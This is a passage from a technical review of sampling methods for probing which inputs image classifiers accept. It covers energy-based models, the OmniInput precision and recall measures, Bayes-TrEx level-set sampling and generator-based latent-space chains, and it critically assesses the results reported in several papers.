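In practice, a chain often stops when the computing budget runs out. Booth and colleagues call the choice of a stopping rule an open problem, because the best methods need either a trusted sampler to compare with or a target distribution with a simple shape, and they had neither. They typically stopped after 500 samples for CLEVR, where rendering each scene takes a lot of computation, and after 2,000 for MNIST and for Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images.

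They then checked whether the classifier's confidence on the samples matched what they had requested. When they requested a confident "4", the average confidence was 0.998, with a standard deviation of 0.008. When they requested CLEVR scenes confidently classified as containing two blue spheres, the average was 0.892 and the standard deviation 0.245, so some samples missed the target badly. Even a perfect score on this check would not show whether the sampler had found every kind of image with the requested confidence.

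A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, since there may be nothing to find. Booth and colleagues searched for ambiguous digits and clothes using a GAN, a network that turns random numbers into realistic images, and found none. They suspected that the classifier was confident about every sharp, realistic image. To test this, they trained another classifier to be unsure about certain images and repeated the search, which then succeeded.

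This is a good control experiment because it shows the sampler can find ambiguous images when a classifier is trained to give uncertain answers. It doesn't rule out a small group of images that are ambiguous for the original classifier. Booth and colleagues also found no ambiguous CLEVR scenes and thought overconfidence was the likely reason there too.

### Short runs in energy-based models

Joint energy-based models need samples during training as well as afterwards, so researchers keep the chains very short. The theory asks for something quite different. Sustek, Sadhu and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilized Training of Joint Energy-Based Models and Their Practical Applications*, give the usual conditions on the step sizes αₜ of a Langevin chain:

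Σ αₜ = ∞ and Σ αₜ² < ∞

The steps have to shrink, but slowly enough that the chain can still travel any distance. Steps of size 1/t satisfy both conditions, much as increments of 1/t do in Wang–Landau, but convergence is guaranteed only as the number of steps goes to infinity. In practice, as Sustek and colleagues explain, researchers use few steps and usually start from images left over from earlier rounds.

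Some researchers deliberately use short runs. Yang and Ji (2021), in *JEM++*, describe a sampler by Nijkamp and colleagues that always starts from random noise and runs only briefly. Nijkamp and colleagues found that the noise added at each step hardly mattered, and that keeping it small seemed to improve the pictures. Yang and Ji observed the same in their experiments and treat sampling as an approximate search for the lowest-energy image.

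Short runs can produce good pictures without sampling from the model's distribution. During training, the network learns from the images the chain returns after, say, 20 steps, so it can adapt until 20 steps produce sensible images. Training doesn't control what the chain would produce after 20,000 steps. Short-run pictures therefore depend on the network, the starting images and the number of steps together. An easy test is to run the chain 10 or 100 times longer. If the pictures keep changing, the original ones weren't samples from the model's distribution.

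Poor samples can also damage the model. Sustek and colleagues noticed that sampled images did not always have energies comparable to those of training images, and that sampler settings that worked early in training could stop working later. Yang and Ji found images with extreme pixel values when training broke down.

The most detailed recent evidence is Knopov's 2026 replication, which trained four joint energy-based models on CIFAR-10. Two used the standard noisy Langevin steps, and two used a predictor-corrector sampler, which alternates a noiseless gradient step with a noisy one. All four runs collapsed between epochs 115 and 132 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), with the loss rising by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 within one epoch. In the two runs with records of that moment, the average log-density of the sampled images dropped from about 0.3 to about −38, while that of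 the training images changed by only about 1. This suggests that the collapse began with the sampled images, although Knopov stresses that it doesn't prove the cause.

The replication also compares starting points. The images accumulated during one of the standard training runs had an FID of 44.5 (lower is better). Images that started from random pixels and went through 1,000 steps had an FID of 52.9, and repeating the procedure with other random starts changed this by only about 0.1. Both figures use the same saved network and 10,000 images. If the results no longer depended on where the chains started, the two figures should have been almost equal. The comparison is imperfect because the accumulated images were produced partly with earlier versions of the network, but it gives no evidence that either set had converged.

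Knopov then compared the two samplers in three ways:

| Test | Langevin | Predictor-corrector |
|---|---|---|
| Images from random starts (FID, lower is better) | 52.89 | 57.76 |
| Telling CIFAR-10 from five other image collections, after training with each sampler (average AUROC) | 0.7022 | 0.7079 |
| The same task, after 20 sampling steps from each test image, in one late-stage Langevin model (average AUROC) | 0.5701 | 0.5706 |

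AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random CIFAR-10 image and a random image from another collection in the right order, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In the last test, the samplers' AUROCs differed by at most 0.007 across ten combinations of dataset and training stage. This agreement is weak evidence of convergence, because both samplers follow the same gradient with the same step size and neither has an accept-or-reject step. Sampling also lowered the AUROC every time. For CIFAR-10 against photographs of house numbers, it fell from 0.568 without sampling to 0.500 after 20 Langevin steps.

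In the training test, the difference between the samplers was 0.0056, similar to the differences between runs of the same sampler, which were 0.0049 for Langevin and 0.0152 for predictor-corrector. When Knopov kept the four trained networks fixed and resampled only the test images, the 95% interval for the difference was 0.0040 to 0.0073, which seems to favour predictor-corrector. Resampling the training runs as well widened the interval to −0.0046 to 0.0161, which includes zero. Relying on a single Markov chain can lead to the same mistake, because thousands of extra images narrow the error bars but don't show how much another chain would have differed. Knopov estimates that doing enough training runs to determine whether the samplers differ would take about 680 hours on an A100 graphics processor.

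## What sampled images show about trained image classifiers

Even if a sampler's counts are wrong, people can look at the images it returns and see what the network accepts as a "1".

### Zeros, ones and black backgrounds

Liu and colleagues sampled two networks that tell 0s from 1s. One was a small convolutional network (CNN), which applies the same filters at every position in an image, and it had 97.8% test accuracy. The other was ResNet-18, a standard network with 18 layers, which had 100% test accuracy.

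Liu and colleagues sketched beforehand what the output distribution might look like, with a large peak at a logit of 0 for static that resembles neither digit and a small peak on each side for the real 0s and 1s. The CNN's actual distribution peaks near −55 and falls steadily from there, with no bump where the real digits are. The CNN therefore classifies most static as a 0, and does so more confidently than for any real 0 in the test set, since no test image had a logit below about −20. As they point out, this is a problem for methods that use low confidence to detect unfamiliar inputs.

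For each range of 5 logit units, they collected 200 images from the CNN. They looked through the images from the highest range and several of the lowest, and found no recognizable digits. If the 200 images from a range were independent draws, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of all images in that range are recognizable digits. The range could still contain a huge number of them. If it contains 10¹⁰⁰⁰ images and only a billionth are digits, there are 10⁹⁹¹ digits in it.

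Black backgrounds became more common in the samples as the logit rose. Liu and colleagues suggest that the CNN may rely heavily on the background, but say more rigorous experiments are needed for a firm conclusion.

The CNN's design makes this plausible. Its last layers average each feature over the image and then combine the averages into a logit. If the averaging covers the whole image, the logit is

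z = b + (1/P) Σₚ sₚ

where b is a constant, P is the number of positions, and sₚ is a score for the small patch of pixels around position p. A network like this can't check whether bright patches line up to form a stroke. It can only add up how strongly each patch favours "1". Most patches in a real 1 are plain black, and MNIST 1s contain less than half as much white as 0s, so counting black patches would separate the two digits fairly well. An image with a black background and some scattered specks could then get a high logit for "1".

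This explanation doesn't directly apply to ResNet-18, whose deeper layers combine information from much larger areas. Yet its samples with logits between −30 and 20 showed similar patterns, with wider noisy borders. Liu and colleagues saw no obvious pattern in samples with logits below −33.

They also tried to explain why static gets the logits of a 0. On average, uniform noise was slightly closer to images of 0s (a distance of 0.312) than to images of 1s (0.324). These figures match the mean squared difference between pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. For a random pixel and a fixed value x, that difference averages

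1/12 + (x − 1/2)²

which is 0.333 whether x is black or white. An all-black image, an all-white image and any drawing in pure black and white are therefore all equally far from noise. Zeros come out slightly closer only because they have more grey pixels, mostly along their outlines. The distance says almost nothing about shape, so it is weak evidence for the explanation.

The network for 5 by 5 images, which had 99.7% test accuracy, is easier to interpret. Its samples with logits from 0 to 20 had white pixels in the centre, while those with logits from −30 to −20 had black ones. A 1 usually passes through the centre of the image and a 0 has a hole there, so the network may have learned to classify images by their centre pixels. That rule would separate 0s from 1s well, but it would also label many images that are neither as one or the other.

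### Precision and recall over all images

OmniInput, the framework in *Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data*, has people score the sampled images, because a few hundred strange images don't show on their own how two classifiers compare. The judges first study the training images, then give each sampled image a score from 0, if it doesn't belong to the class at all, to 1, if it clearly does. The average score in a logit bin is called the precision per bin, r(z).

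To judge a classifier that accepts every image with a logit of at least λ, we have to combine the bins. Each bin counts in proportion to ρ(z), the number of images it contains:

precision(λ) = Σ r(z)ρ(z) / Σ ρ(z)

recall(λ) ∝ Σ r(z)ρ(z)

All the sums run over logits z ≥ λ. Precision is the share of accepted images that people would accept too. Recall is the share of all good images that the classifier accepts. Its formula uses a proportionality sign because nobody knows how many good images exist. That number doesn't depend on the threshold λ, so the unnormalized recall still shows how recall changes with λ.

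An invented classifier with three bins shows why the weights matter.

| Logit | Images, ρ(z) | Average score, r(z) | Good images in the bin | Good images accepted with this threshold | Precision with this threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.90 | 90 | 90 | 90% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.50 | 5,000 | 5,090 | 50.4% |
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 20,000 | 25,090 | 2.5% |

A plain average of the three scores would be 0.47, but only 2.5% of all the images in the table are good. Raising the threshold from 0 to 10 increases precision to 90% and loses more than 99% of the good images.

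For real networks the bins differ far more in size. If S falls by 7.5 per unit of logit, each bin has about 1,800 times as many images as the next one up. Almost all accepted images then lie just above the threshold, so the precision is practically equal to r(λ). This makes precision insensitive to errors in the height of the curve. Even if the true slope were half as steep, each bin would still have more than 40 times as many images as the next. Recall is more sensitive, because any error in ρ(z) affects it directly.

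Judging the images takes little work. The December 2023 version of the paper found 40 to 50 annotated images per bin to be enough, although it tested this on only one network. Simple statistics supports this figure, since the standard error of r(z) with 50 independent yes-or-no judgements is at most 0.07. That is small enough to easily separate a bin of mostly good images from a bin of mostly bad ones, but not a precision of 1% from one of 0.001%, because both will usually produce 50 bad images. People can also disagree. When two people scored the same sampled texts in a later version of the paper, the reported variation in r(z) was between 0.01 and 0.05.

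Comparing the recall of two classifiers is harder. The unknown number of good images is the same for both, so it cancels, but a sampler often gives ρ(z) only up to an unknown factor that differs between the two runs. The later version proposes to fix the scale with the inputs that both models place in a chosen output range. In its example, one model places 500 inputs in the range, the other places 200, and 100 inputs are common to both. About 10 of 50 samples from the first model will be common inputs, and about 25 of 50 from the second. Dividing the number of samples by the number of common inputs gives 50/10 = 5 for the first model and 50/25 = 2 for the second, so their ratio, 5 to 2, matches the true ratio of 500 to 200.

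This works only if the two sets of samples overlap. If one classifier's samples are all dark static and the other's are all readable digits, the sets may have no images in common, and the formula then divides by zero. For raw MNIST images, scaling each classifier's counts to the known total avoids the problem.

The paper argues that two classifiers can be compared fairly on different images. Its analogy is two models that search the internet for fluent sentences. If one returns repeated words and the other returns mostly fluent sentences, the second has done better, since both had the same task and the same pool to choose from. The argument is sound as long as both samplers work equally well. If one chain gets stuck in an unrepresentative region of the input space, its images will make the classifier look worse than it is.

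### Four kinds of "1"

The December 2023 version of *Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data* applied these measures to several classifiers of 0s and 1s. Liu and colleagues say in the abstract of the 2025 journal version that they evaluated computer vision models, but they give no figures there, so the image results here come from the 2023 version.

| Classifier | What it accepts as a "1" |
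|---|---|
| Small CNN | Unrecognizable images with black backgrounds |
| Fully connected network | Zeros with black and white reversed |
| ResNet trained on images with added noise | Noisy but recognizable 1s |
| Energy-based model | Clean 1s with less variety |

The reversed zeros have a simple explanation. In a fully connected network, every unit in the first layer receives every pixel. The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If f(x) = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, with pixels between 0 and 1, the photographic negative x̄ has the logit

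f(x̄) = 2b + Σ wᵢ − f(x)

In a linear classifier with pixel values from 0 to 1, the logits of an image and its negative always add up to 2b + Σ wᵢ. If this sum is close to zero, a 0 with a logit of −10 has a negative with a logit of about 10. The classifier has learned that white pixels around the ring count against a "1", so black pixels there count in favour. Ordinary training doesn't correct this, because the training set contains no negatives of digits. A network with several layers isn't linear, but it can behave roughly this way.

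The comparison doesn't establish that noise produced the recognizable 1s, because the noise-trained ResNet also differs from the small CNN in architecture, and no ResNet with ordinary training was included. The earlier study by Liu and colleagues partly supplies that missing case. Their ordinary ResNet-18 gave samples much like the CNN's, although that run hadn't converged. Adding noise to the CNN's training images also failed to produce recognizable samples. These results suggest that noise helps only when the network can represent the shape of a digit. But they come from a handful of trained networks, and Liu and colleagues warn that another random initialization could give different results.

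### Why samples are noisy unless training prevents it

Samples from a classifier that responds to the shape of a 1 and ignores noise would still be noisy, because noisy images vastly outnumber clean ones. If each stroke pixel in a drawing of a 1 can take any of the 100 brightest grey levels, and each background pixel any of the 100 darkest, there are 100⁷⁸⁴ possible images, all showing a bright 1 on a dark background. Limiting each pixel to the 20 most extreme levels leaves 20⁷⁸⁴ cleaner images, fewer by a factor of about 10⁵⁴⁸. If all these images have the same logit, a fair sampler will practically never return one of the cleaner ones.

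If the sampler has mixed well, clean samples from an energy-based model therefore show that the model gives noisy versions of a digit different logits from clean versions. This may also be why its samples vary less, though a chain that hasn't moved far would also produce less varied samples. The counting argument also implies that a classifier that accepts noisy 1s has higher recall than one that accepts only clean 1s, because it accepts far more of the images that people would recognize as 1s.

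The same numbers show how hard it is to reach high precision. The 100⁷⁸⁴ noisy versions of one drawing make up about 1 in 10³²⁰ of all possible images. There are fewer than 10²³⁶ ways to draw a 1, since that is the number of all possible MNIST-sized pictures in pure black and white. All the bright-on-dark 1s of this kind therefore make up less than 1 in 10⁸⁴ images. For half the images at some logit to be such 1s, the classifier has to give other logits to nearly all other images.

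### Airplanes, automobiles and a misleading score

A photograph classifier has even more possible inputs to get wrong. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the entropy can reach about 17,035, compared with 4,347 for MNIST. A ResNet in the 2023 version of OmniInput told airplanes from automobiles with 93.34% accuracy on test photographs, but its precision over the input space was almost zero.

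These two figures are compatible because the accuracy applies only to photographs of airplanes and automobiles, while the precision applies to every array of pixels the network accepts. A high logit alone is therefore no evidence that an arbitrary array of pixels shows a vehicle.

An automatic score could save the work of judging, but the same study found a case in which this went wrong. The FID score ranked meaningless samples alongside samples that showed clear digits. FID passes real and generated images through a network trained on photographs and compares the resulting features:

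FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^(1/2))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average features of the two sets, C₁ and C₂ are their covariance matrices, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The score depends only on these means and covariances. With a single feature, it reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the feature is 0 for half of the real images and 2 for the other half, it has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Generated images whose features follow a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation get a perfect FID of zero, even though most of them have values that no real image has.

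The features are a second weakness, since a network trained on photographs needn't have features that separate a 1 from a speckled black square.

### What each kind of training constrains

Ordinary classifiers learn by minimizing the cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln p(y|x) over the training images x and their labels y. For the 0s and 1s in MNIST, this loss has one term for each of the 12,665 training images and none for the other 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images. Two networks can therefore have the same loss but completely different logits for images of static. Each network's architecture, starting weights and way of generalizing from the training images determine those logits.

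Training with added noise applies the loss to images near each training image as well. For example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 per pixel moves an MNIST image a distance of about 0.3 × √784, or 8.4. Uniform static is about 16 away from a black-and-white digit, so the noisy images lie roughly half as far from the originals as static does, and the network is still trained to classify them by the digit they show.

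Adversarial training covers a similar region but chooses the images differently. For each training image, it looks for the small change δ that makes the loss as large as possible, and then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss:

minimize the average of max L(x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel

With ε = 0.3, the change can again cover a distance of up to 8.4. Adversarial training searches for the direction that would mislead the network, which random noise seldom points in. Darkening or brightening the background would easily mislead a network that counts black patches, so training would push it towards using features that are harder to fake.

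Energy-based training isn't confined to the surroundings of the data. It raises the log-density of training images and lowers that of images sampled from the model. If F(x) = ln Σ_y exp(f_y(x)), the gradient of the log-density with respect to the network's weights θ is

∇_θ ln p(x) = ∇_θ F(x) − E[∇_θ F(x′)]

where the average E runs over images x′ drawn from the model itself. If the chain returns speckled black squares, the second term lowers F for speckled black squares, and the next chain has less reason to go there. In effect, the inputs that a sampler would find after ordinary training become counterexamples during energy-based training.

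Grathwohl and colleagues note that this method resembles adversarial training. Both use gradients to create images that strongly activate part of the network, then change the weights to weaken that activation. They also point to earlier work in which classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes could generate convincing images, fill in missing parts of a picture and turn an image of one class into another. The procedure used for these tasks refined an image step by step, much like Langevin sampling.

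### Joint energy-based models

The joint energy-based model of 2019 was an early demonstration that one network could classify well and also produce recognizable samples. Its training uses the identity

ln p(x, y) = ln p(x) + ln p(y|x)

Grathwohl and colleagues trained the second term with ordinary cross-entropy, which needs no sampling, and the first with samples from short chains. When they instead trained ln p(x|y) + ln p(y), which equals the same quantity, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.9% to 30.1% and FID rose from 38.4 to 61.8. Short chains give biased gradients, and in this version the bias also affects the classification.

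Most of the model's 2.9-point gap in accuracy to a comparable standard classifier probably comes from the removal of batch normalization, a common component that makes a network's output for one image depend on the other images in its batch. Removing it alone lowered accuracy from 95.8% to 93.6%, which leaves 0.7 points attributable to energy-based training. The researchers later trained such models with batch normalization.

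When sampled for a particular class, the energy-based model produced small, recognizable pictures on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a collection of house numbers, all with settings tuned on CIFAR-10. Its image quality was still behind that of the best generators of 2019, which had an FID of about 25. On CIFAR-100, a comparable standard classifier was badly overconfident, while the energy-based model's confidence closely matched its accuracy. The energy-based model was two points less accurate, however (72.2% against 74.2%).

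These pictures are good evidence that the training changed which images the network favours. They are weaker evidence about the full range of images it accepts, because they come from short chains with very little noise. Later researchers worked mainly on keeping the training stable, though all of Knopov's runs still collapsed.

A study from May 2026 used these models to ask whether such training makes a network's perception more like a person's. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained a series of 11 networks that differed only in the balance between the two terms. Each network maximized

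α × (‖∇L_G‖⁻¹ ‖∇L_D‖) × L_G + (1 − α) × L_D

where L_D is the average of ln p(y|x), L_G is the average of ln p(x), and α runs from 0 for a pure classifier to 1 for a pure model of the images. The factor in brackets is the ratio of the two gradients' sizes. Without it, one term could be many times stronger than the other, and α would no longer measure the balance.

They compared the networks with people on six tests:

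- which of two distorted image patches looks more like the original
- how glossy a surface looks
- how people's answers divide when a small photograph is ambiguous
- which distorted photographs people get wrong
- whether an object's shape or its texture decides the answer when the two conflict
- which parts of a photograph people find useful for recognizing the object

On every test, the network most like people had an intermediate α, often around 0.5.

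The best network on each of the six tests had an intermediate value of α, but this is less striking because nine of the 11 networks did. If α made no difference and the tests were independent, an intermediate network would still come first on all six about 30% of the time. The clustering of the best values around 0.5 is better evidence because it is less likely to arise by chance. The design also improves on earlier comparisons, which usually involved models with different architectures and training data. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite one 2026 result in which blurring the inputs of an ordinary classifier reproduced part of the supposed advantage of generative models.

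The study supports the idea that learning about p(x) changes what a network responds to, but researchers chose the test images. A network could match people's judgements of gloss and still classify static as a teapot. In the tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the networks also worked on compressed codes from a separately trained autoencoder rather than on pixels. A chain in that space can return only images that the autoencoder can produce, so clean samples would be weaker evidence of what the classifier has learned.

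In one experiment that comes closer to sampling, the researchers ran Langevin steps from each image towards higher density under the model before classifying it. This made the network rely more on shape, without retraining. If the model had assigned high density to speckled textures, the steps would more likely have led away from the shapes that people use to recognize objects.

### Do other methods find the same images?

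Researchers can look for accepted inputs without sampling them fairly. Network inversion means finding an input that produces a chosen output, and activation maximization is one form of it. These methods don't depend on a flat histogram or an estimate of ρ(z), so they are a useful check on the samplers.

Sampling an ordinary classifier often produces images that people can't recognize but the classifier labels with high confidence. Liu and colleagues, who used Wang–Landau sampling, connect their results with *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled*, a 2015 paper by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune. That paper used artificial evolution and gradient ascent to find such images, including static that a network classified as a lion. The unrecognizable "0" in the blog post on classifiers as generators is another example. Evolution doesn't require a gradient or an acceptance rule, so the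 unrecognizable images are unlikely to be an artefact of Wang–Landau sampling.

Both search methods can also produce recognizable images. Gradient-based refinement produces convincing pictures from classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes, and OmniInput's sampling produced clean digits from the energy-based model. Because the two methods are quite different, these results suggest that training, rather than the search method, largely determines whether the images are recognizable.

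But inversion can't show how common these images are. A search for images with a high logit may find a speckled square because such squares fill most of the accepted region, or because one happened to lie near its starting point. Adding a learned image generator or a penalty for rough textures can make the results look much better without changing the classifier. Only a method that counts images, or draws them with known probabilities, can show that unrecognizable images outnumber real digits at the same logit.

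## Sampling realistic inputs with a generative model

Someone who plans to use a classifier on handwritten digits may not mind that it also accepts static. They want to know which plausible images it would classify as a "1", and in what proportions. Answering this takes a second model, the prior over inputs p(x). For a fixed class c, Bayes' rule combines it with the classifier's probability p(c|x):

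p(x|c) = p(x) × p(c|x) / p(c) ∝ p(x) × p(c|x)

Here p(c) is the average of p(c|x) over images from the prior. It is the same for every image, so a sampler doesn't need it.

The prior usually has far more influence than the classifier on which accepted images get sampled. If the classifier gives a speckled square a probability of 99.9% and a readable "1" a probability of 90%, that difference favors the square by a factor of only 1.11. A prior learned from real digits could easily favor the "1" by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰. The samples are therefore close to ordinary draws from the prior, restricted to images that the classifier confidently accepts.

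When an output is common, a researcher can sample its inputs without a Markov chain by drawing images from the prior and keeping each one with probability p(c|x). The kept images follow p(x|c) exactly. This takes 1/p(c) draws per sample on average, or ten if the ten digits are equally common. Rare outputs require many more draws, so a Markov chain becomes useful for them.

### Moving the chain into latent space

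An image prior is usually a generator, a network g that turns a list of random numbers z, the latent code, into an image x = g(z). GANs are one kind, and variational autoencoders (VAEs), which learn to compress images into codes and rebuild them, are another. Both can produce images quickly, but neither offers a practical way to compute p(x) exactly, which a Markov chain over pixels would need.

A chain over codes avoids this problem because the codes have a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. It targets p(z) × p(c|g(z)), and the researcher passes each sampled code through g. The images have the right distribution even if several codes produce the same one. With finitely many codes, the total weight of those that produce x is

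Σ p(z) × p(c|g(z)) = p(c|x) × Σ p(z) = p(c|x) × p(x)

where both sums run over the codes with g(z) = x. Venkatraman, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Outsourced Diffusion Sampling*, prove the general version, in which g need not be invertible or smooth.

With symmetric proposals, the acceptance probability is

A = min{1, exp((‖z‖² − ‖z′‖²)/2) × p(c|g(z′)) / p(c|g(z))}

Booth and colleagues use digit generators whose codes have only five numbers, so their chain moves in five dimensions instead of 784. However, the chain can only return images that the generator can produce.

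### Two early systems

Xu, Acuña and Duvenaud, in *Generating Class-conditional Images with Gradient-based Inference* (2016), started from a method that searched for the code z that maximized p(z) × p(c|g(z)). This method tended to produce over-saturated pictures, which they call "super-stimuli", unless it clipped the codes to a range typical of the class. They replaced the search with MALA, the corrected Langevin sampler, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which produced natural-looking pictures without clipping but needed 6,000 steps instead of 200.

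Some of the pictures contained more than the requested object, such as a beacon with a sunset or a lipstick among other makeup. The lipstick picture came from a chain with clipping, which no longer samples from the stated target. Xu and colleagues also used a separate network to estimate the probability that each picture was real. The average log-probability was −6.00 for the clipped search, −7.96 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and −9.79 for MALA. The gap between the first and the last is a factor of 44 in probability, although Xu and colleagues describe the scores as very close.

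Plug and Play Generative Networks, which Nguyen and colleagues introduced the same year, split the Langevin step into three terms:

x′ = x + ε₁ ∇log p(x) + ε₂ ∇log p(c|x) + ε₃ ξ

The first term moves the sample towards images that are plausible in general, the second moves it towards the chosen class, and the third adds random noise ξ. Older methods fit the same formula. Gradient ascent without a prior has ε₁ = ε₃ = 0, and penalizing large pixel values is equivalent to using a Gaussian prior and no noise.

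The first term requires the slope of an unknown density. Nguyen and colleagues estimated it with a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove Gaussian noise of variance σ² from images. If R(x) is its output, then

∇log p(x) ≈ (R(x) − x) / σ²

For example, if x is a single number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the best denoiser returns x/(1 + σ²). The formula then gives −x/(1 + σ²), which is close to the true slope, −x, when σ is small.

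A chain over pixels mixed slowly, and the autoencoder that supplied its prior modelled images poorly. The researchers instead ran the chain over 4,096 features from inside an image classifier and used a generator to turn the features into pictures. In one version, the classifier's term had 100,000 times the weight of the autoencoder's. At that ratio, raising the classifier's confidence from 90% to 91% makes up for a drop in the prior by a factor of e¹¹⁰⁵. The pictures can show what the classifier accepts, but how often each kind of picture appears doesn't follow Bayes' rule.

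The method can also target a unit inside a network. It produced human faces, dog faces and objects that barely resemble faces, such as the windows of a house, for a unit that earlier researchers had identified as a face detector. A search for a single maximum could easily have returned only one of these.

### Bayes-TrEx and inputs with a chosen confidence

Bayes-TrEx, the level-set sampler by Booth and colleagues, can look for inputs at any confidence level, but the set of inputs with exactly that confidence is too thin to sample directly. Random proposals almost never land on it, and the target density is zero everywhere else, so there is no gradient to follow towards it.

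They therefore widened the level set with a Gaussian. If f(x) is the classifier's confidence and p* the requested one, the new target is

p(z) × exp(−(f(g(z)) − p*)² / (2σ²))

with σ = 0.05. When p* is 0.5, an image with a confidence of 0.55 keeps 61% of the maximum weight, one with 0.6 keeps 14%, and one with 0.7 keeps only 0.03%. As σ shrinks towards zero, the samples approach the exact level set but become harder to obtain.

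To find images split evenly between classes i and j, the sampler targets a difference of 0 between the two classes' confidences. It also targets a gap of 0.5 between the smaller of the two and the highest confidence among the other classes. These two targets need two Gaussians, however many classes there are.

The relaxed target works poorly when the chain starts at an input whose class probability is far from p*. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the requested class a probability of one in a million, and p* is 1. For a small increase in the logit, the log of the Gaussian rises at a rate of only about 0.0004 per unit, while log p(c|x) rises at a rate of about 1. The prior can then easily outweigh the Gaussian's pull towards the class.

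For the rendered scenes of CLEVR, the latent code is a description of the scene, including each object's position, shape and colour. The renderer provides no gradient, so Booth and colleagues used random-walk Metropolis, which proposes small shifts in position and occasional changes of colour or other attributes. For digits and clothing they used the No-U-Turn sampler. Each step took 3.75 seconds for scenes and 1.18 seconds for digits, and typical runs took about 31 and 39 minutes respectively.

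The next table shows how closely some of their samples matched the request.

| Requested output | Images the sampler could produce | Average confidence | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% "1", 50% "7" | Digits from a VAE | 49.0%, 48.9% | 2.4, 2.5 points |
| 20% "8", 80% "9" | Digits from a VAE | 17.0%, 78.8% | 3.9, 4.0 points |
| 100% "8" | Digits from a GAN trained without 8s | 98.2% | 2.4 points |
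| 100% "one cube" | Scenes without cubes | 92.9% | 6.2 points |
| 100% "one sphere" | Scenes without spheres | 84.3% | 26.6 points |
| 100% "two cylinders" | Scenes without cylinders | 54.5% | 23.0 points |

The last request mostly failed, although one scene reached 90.2%. Requesting answers between two classes can suggest which features separate them. For example, as the requested answer moved from 8 to 9, the digit's lower loop generally shrank to a stroke.

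### Removing a class from the generator

If the generator can't generate images of a class, every image that the classifier confidently assigns to that class is a mistake. Booth and colleagues used this to collect errors without first labelling any images. With 1s removed from the GAN's training data, the classifier mistook some thin 8s for 1s. With 4s removed, it mistook particular styles of 6 and 9 for 4s. In Fashion-MNIST, it mistook chunky shoes for bags, but the researchers found nothing that it mistook for trousers.

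Removing a shape from the rendering program's list guarantees that it won't appear in a scene, because the program places only the shapes on that list. A learned generator, however, may still draw a class that was left out of its training data. The generator in Plug and Play Generative Networks had never trained on hotel rooms or alleys, but it drew recognizable ones when Nguyen and colleagues paired it with a classifier of places. Similarly, a GAN that has never trained on 1s might still draw an 8 so thin that people, like the classifier, would read it as a 1, so someone has to look at the images.

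The clearest result comes from a scene of three cylinders and two spheres, for which the classifier reported one cube with 93.5% confidence. Booth and colleagues rendered the scene again with each object missing in turn:

| Missing object | Confidence in "one cube" |
|---|---|
| None | 93.5% |
| Red metal cylinder | 29.0% |
| Green cylinder | 68.5% |
| Green sphere | 81.2% |
| Red rubber cylinder | 99.0% |
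| Purple sphere | 99.4% |

The classifier had apparently taken the red metal cylinder for a cube. The other objects also mattered, since removing the green cylinder caused a 25-point drop.

A saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect the output, had already highlighted the red metal cylinder. In another scene, where the classifier wrongly detected a sphere, the map was misleading. It mainly highlighted a red cone and a blue cylinder, but removing either one left the answer unchanged. The cause was a grey cone that the map had barely marked.

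### A domain-adapted classifier

Researchers can also use sampling to compare two classifiers on images unlike those they learned from. Booth and colleagues trained a baseline classifier on photographs of house numbers and tested it on MNIST, where it reached 61% accuracy. A second classifier used ADDA, a technique that adapts a network to new images using unlabelled examples, and reached 71%.

They then used a GAN to sample digits that each classifier labelled with high confidence, and checked ten per class by hand. The baseline was right 80% of the time and ADDA 72% (the preprint's main text says 71%, but its table and the published version say 72%). They concluded that ADDA is more overconfident than the baseline.

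The evidence for that general conclusion is weak. With 100 images each, the eight-point difference is only about 1.3 standard errors, even if the images are independent. Most of the difference also comes from one digit. All ten of ADDA's confident "1"s were really 0s, while the baseline got six of its ten right. Without that class, the accuracies are 82% for the baseline and 80% for ADDA. The sampler did find that ADDA confidently mistakes some 0s for 1s. But if the chain for "1" stayed in one region of the latent space, ten images from it don't show how common this mistake is.

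### Is it the classifier or the generator?

A feature in the samples may come from the generator. If 60% of sampled "dogs" stand on grass, the classifier may respond to grass, or the generator may simply draw a lot of it. Unconditional draws from the same generator help to separate these explanations, because

(share of samples with grass) / (share of all generated images with grass) = p(dog|grass) / p(dog)

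If 60% of all generated images have grass, the samples provide no evidence that grass matters. If only 20% do, the classifier's average probability of "dog" is three times as high for images with grass as for all images. That doesn't show that the classifier uses the grass, since the generator may usually draw dogs outdoors. Changing the grass while keeping the dog would be a better test, much like removing the red cylinder.

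Changing the generator can also change the conclusion about how easy ambiguous digits are to find. Booth and colleagues found them with a VAE, but only rarely with a GAN. The VAE produces blurrier digits, with an FID of 72.3 against 11.8 for the GAN.

Their follow-up test, described earlier, led them to blame the classifier's confidence about sharp digits rather than the GAN. That test used a classifier made to split its answer evenly between each digit and the next one, and sampling worked for all ten pairs.

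This was a much easier task than the original one. For the pair 0 and 1, every image of a 0 was now a correct answer, and about a tenth of the GAN's images are 0s. Among real test digits, only 12 in 10,000 had been ambiguous for the original classifier, across all pairs. A sampler that can find images making up a tenth of the GAN's output could still miss ones that rare. Drawing a million images from the GAN and counting the ambiguous ones would settle the question without a Markov chain.

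### Diffusion models that aim to sample

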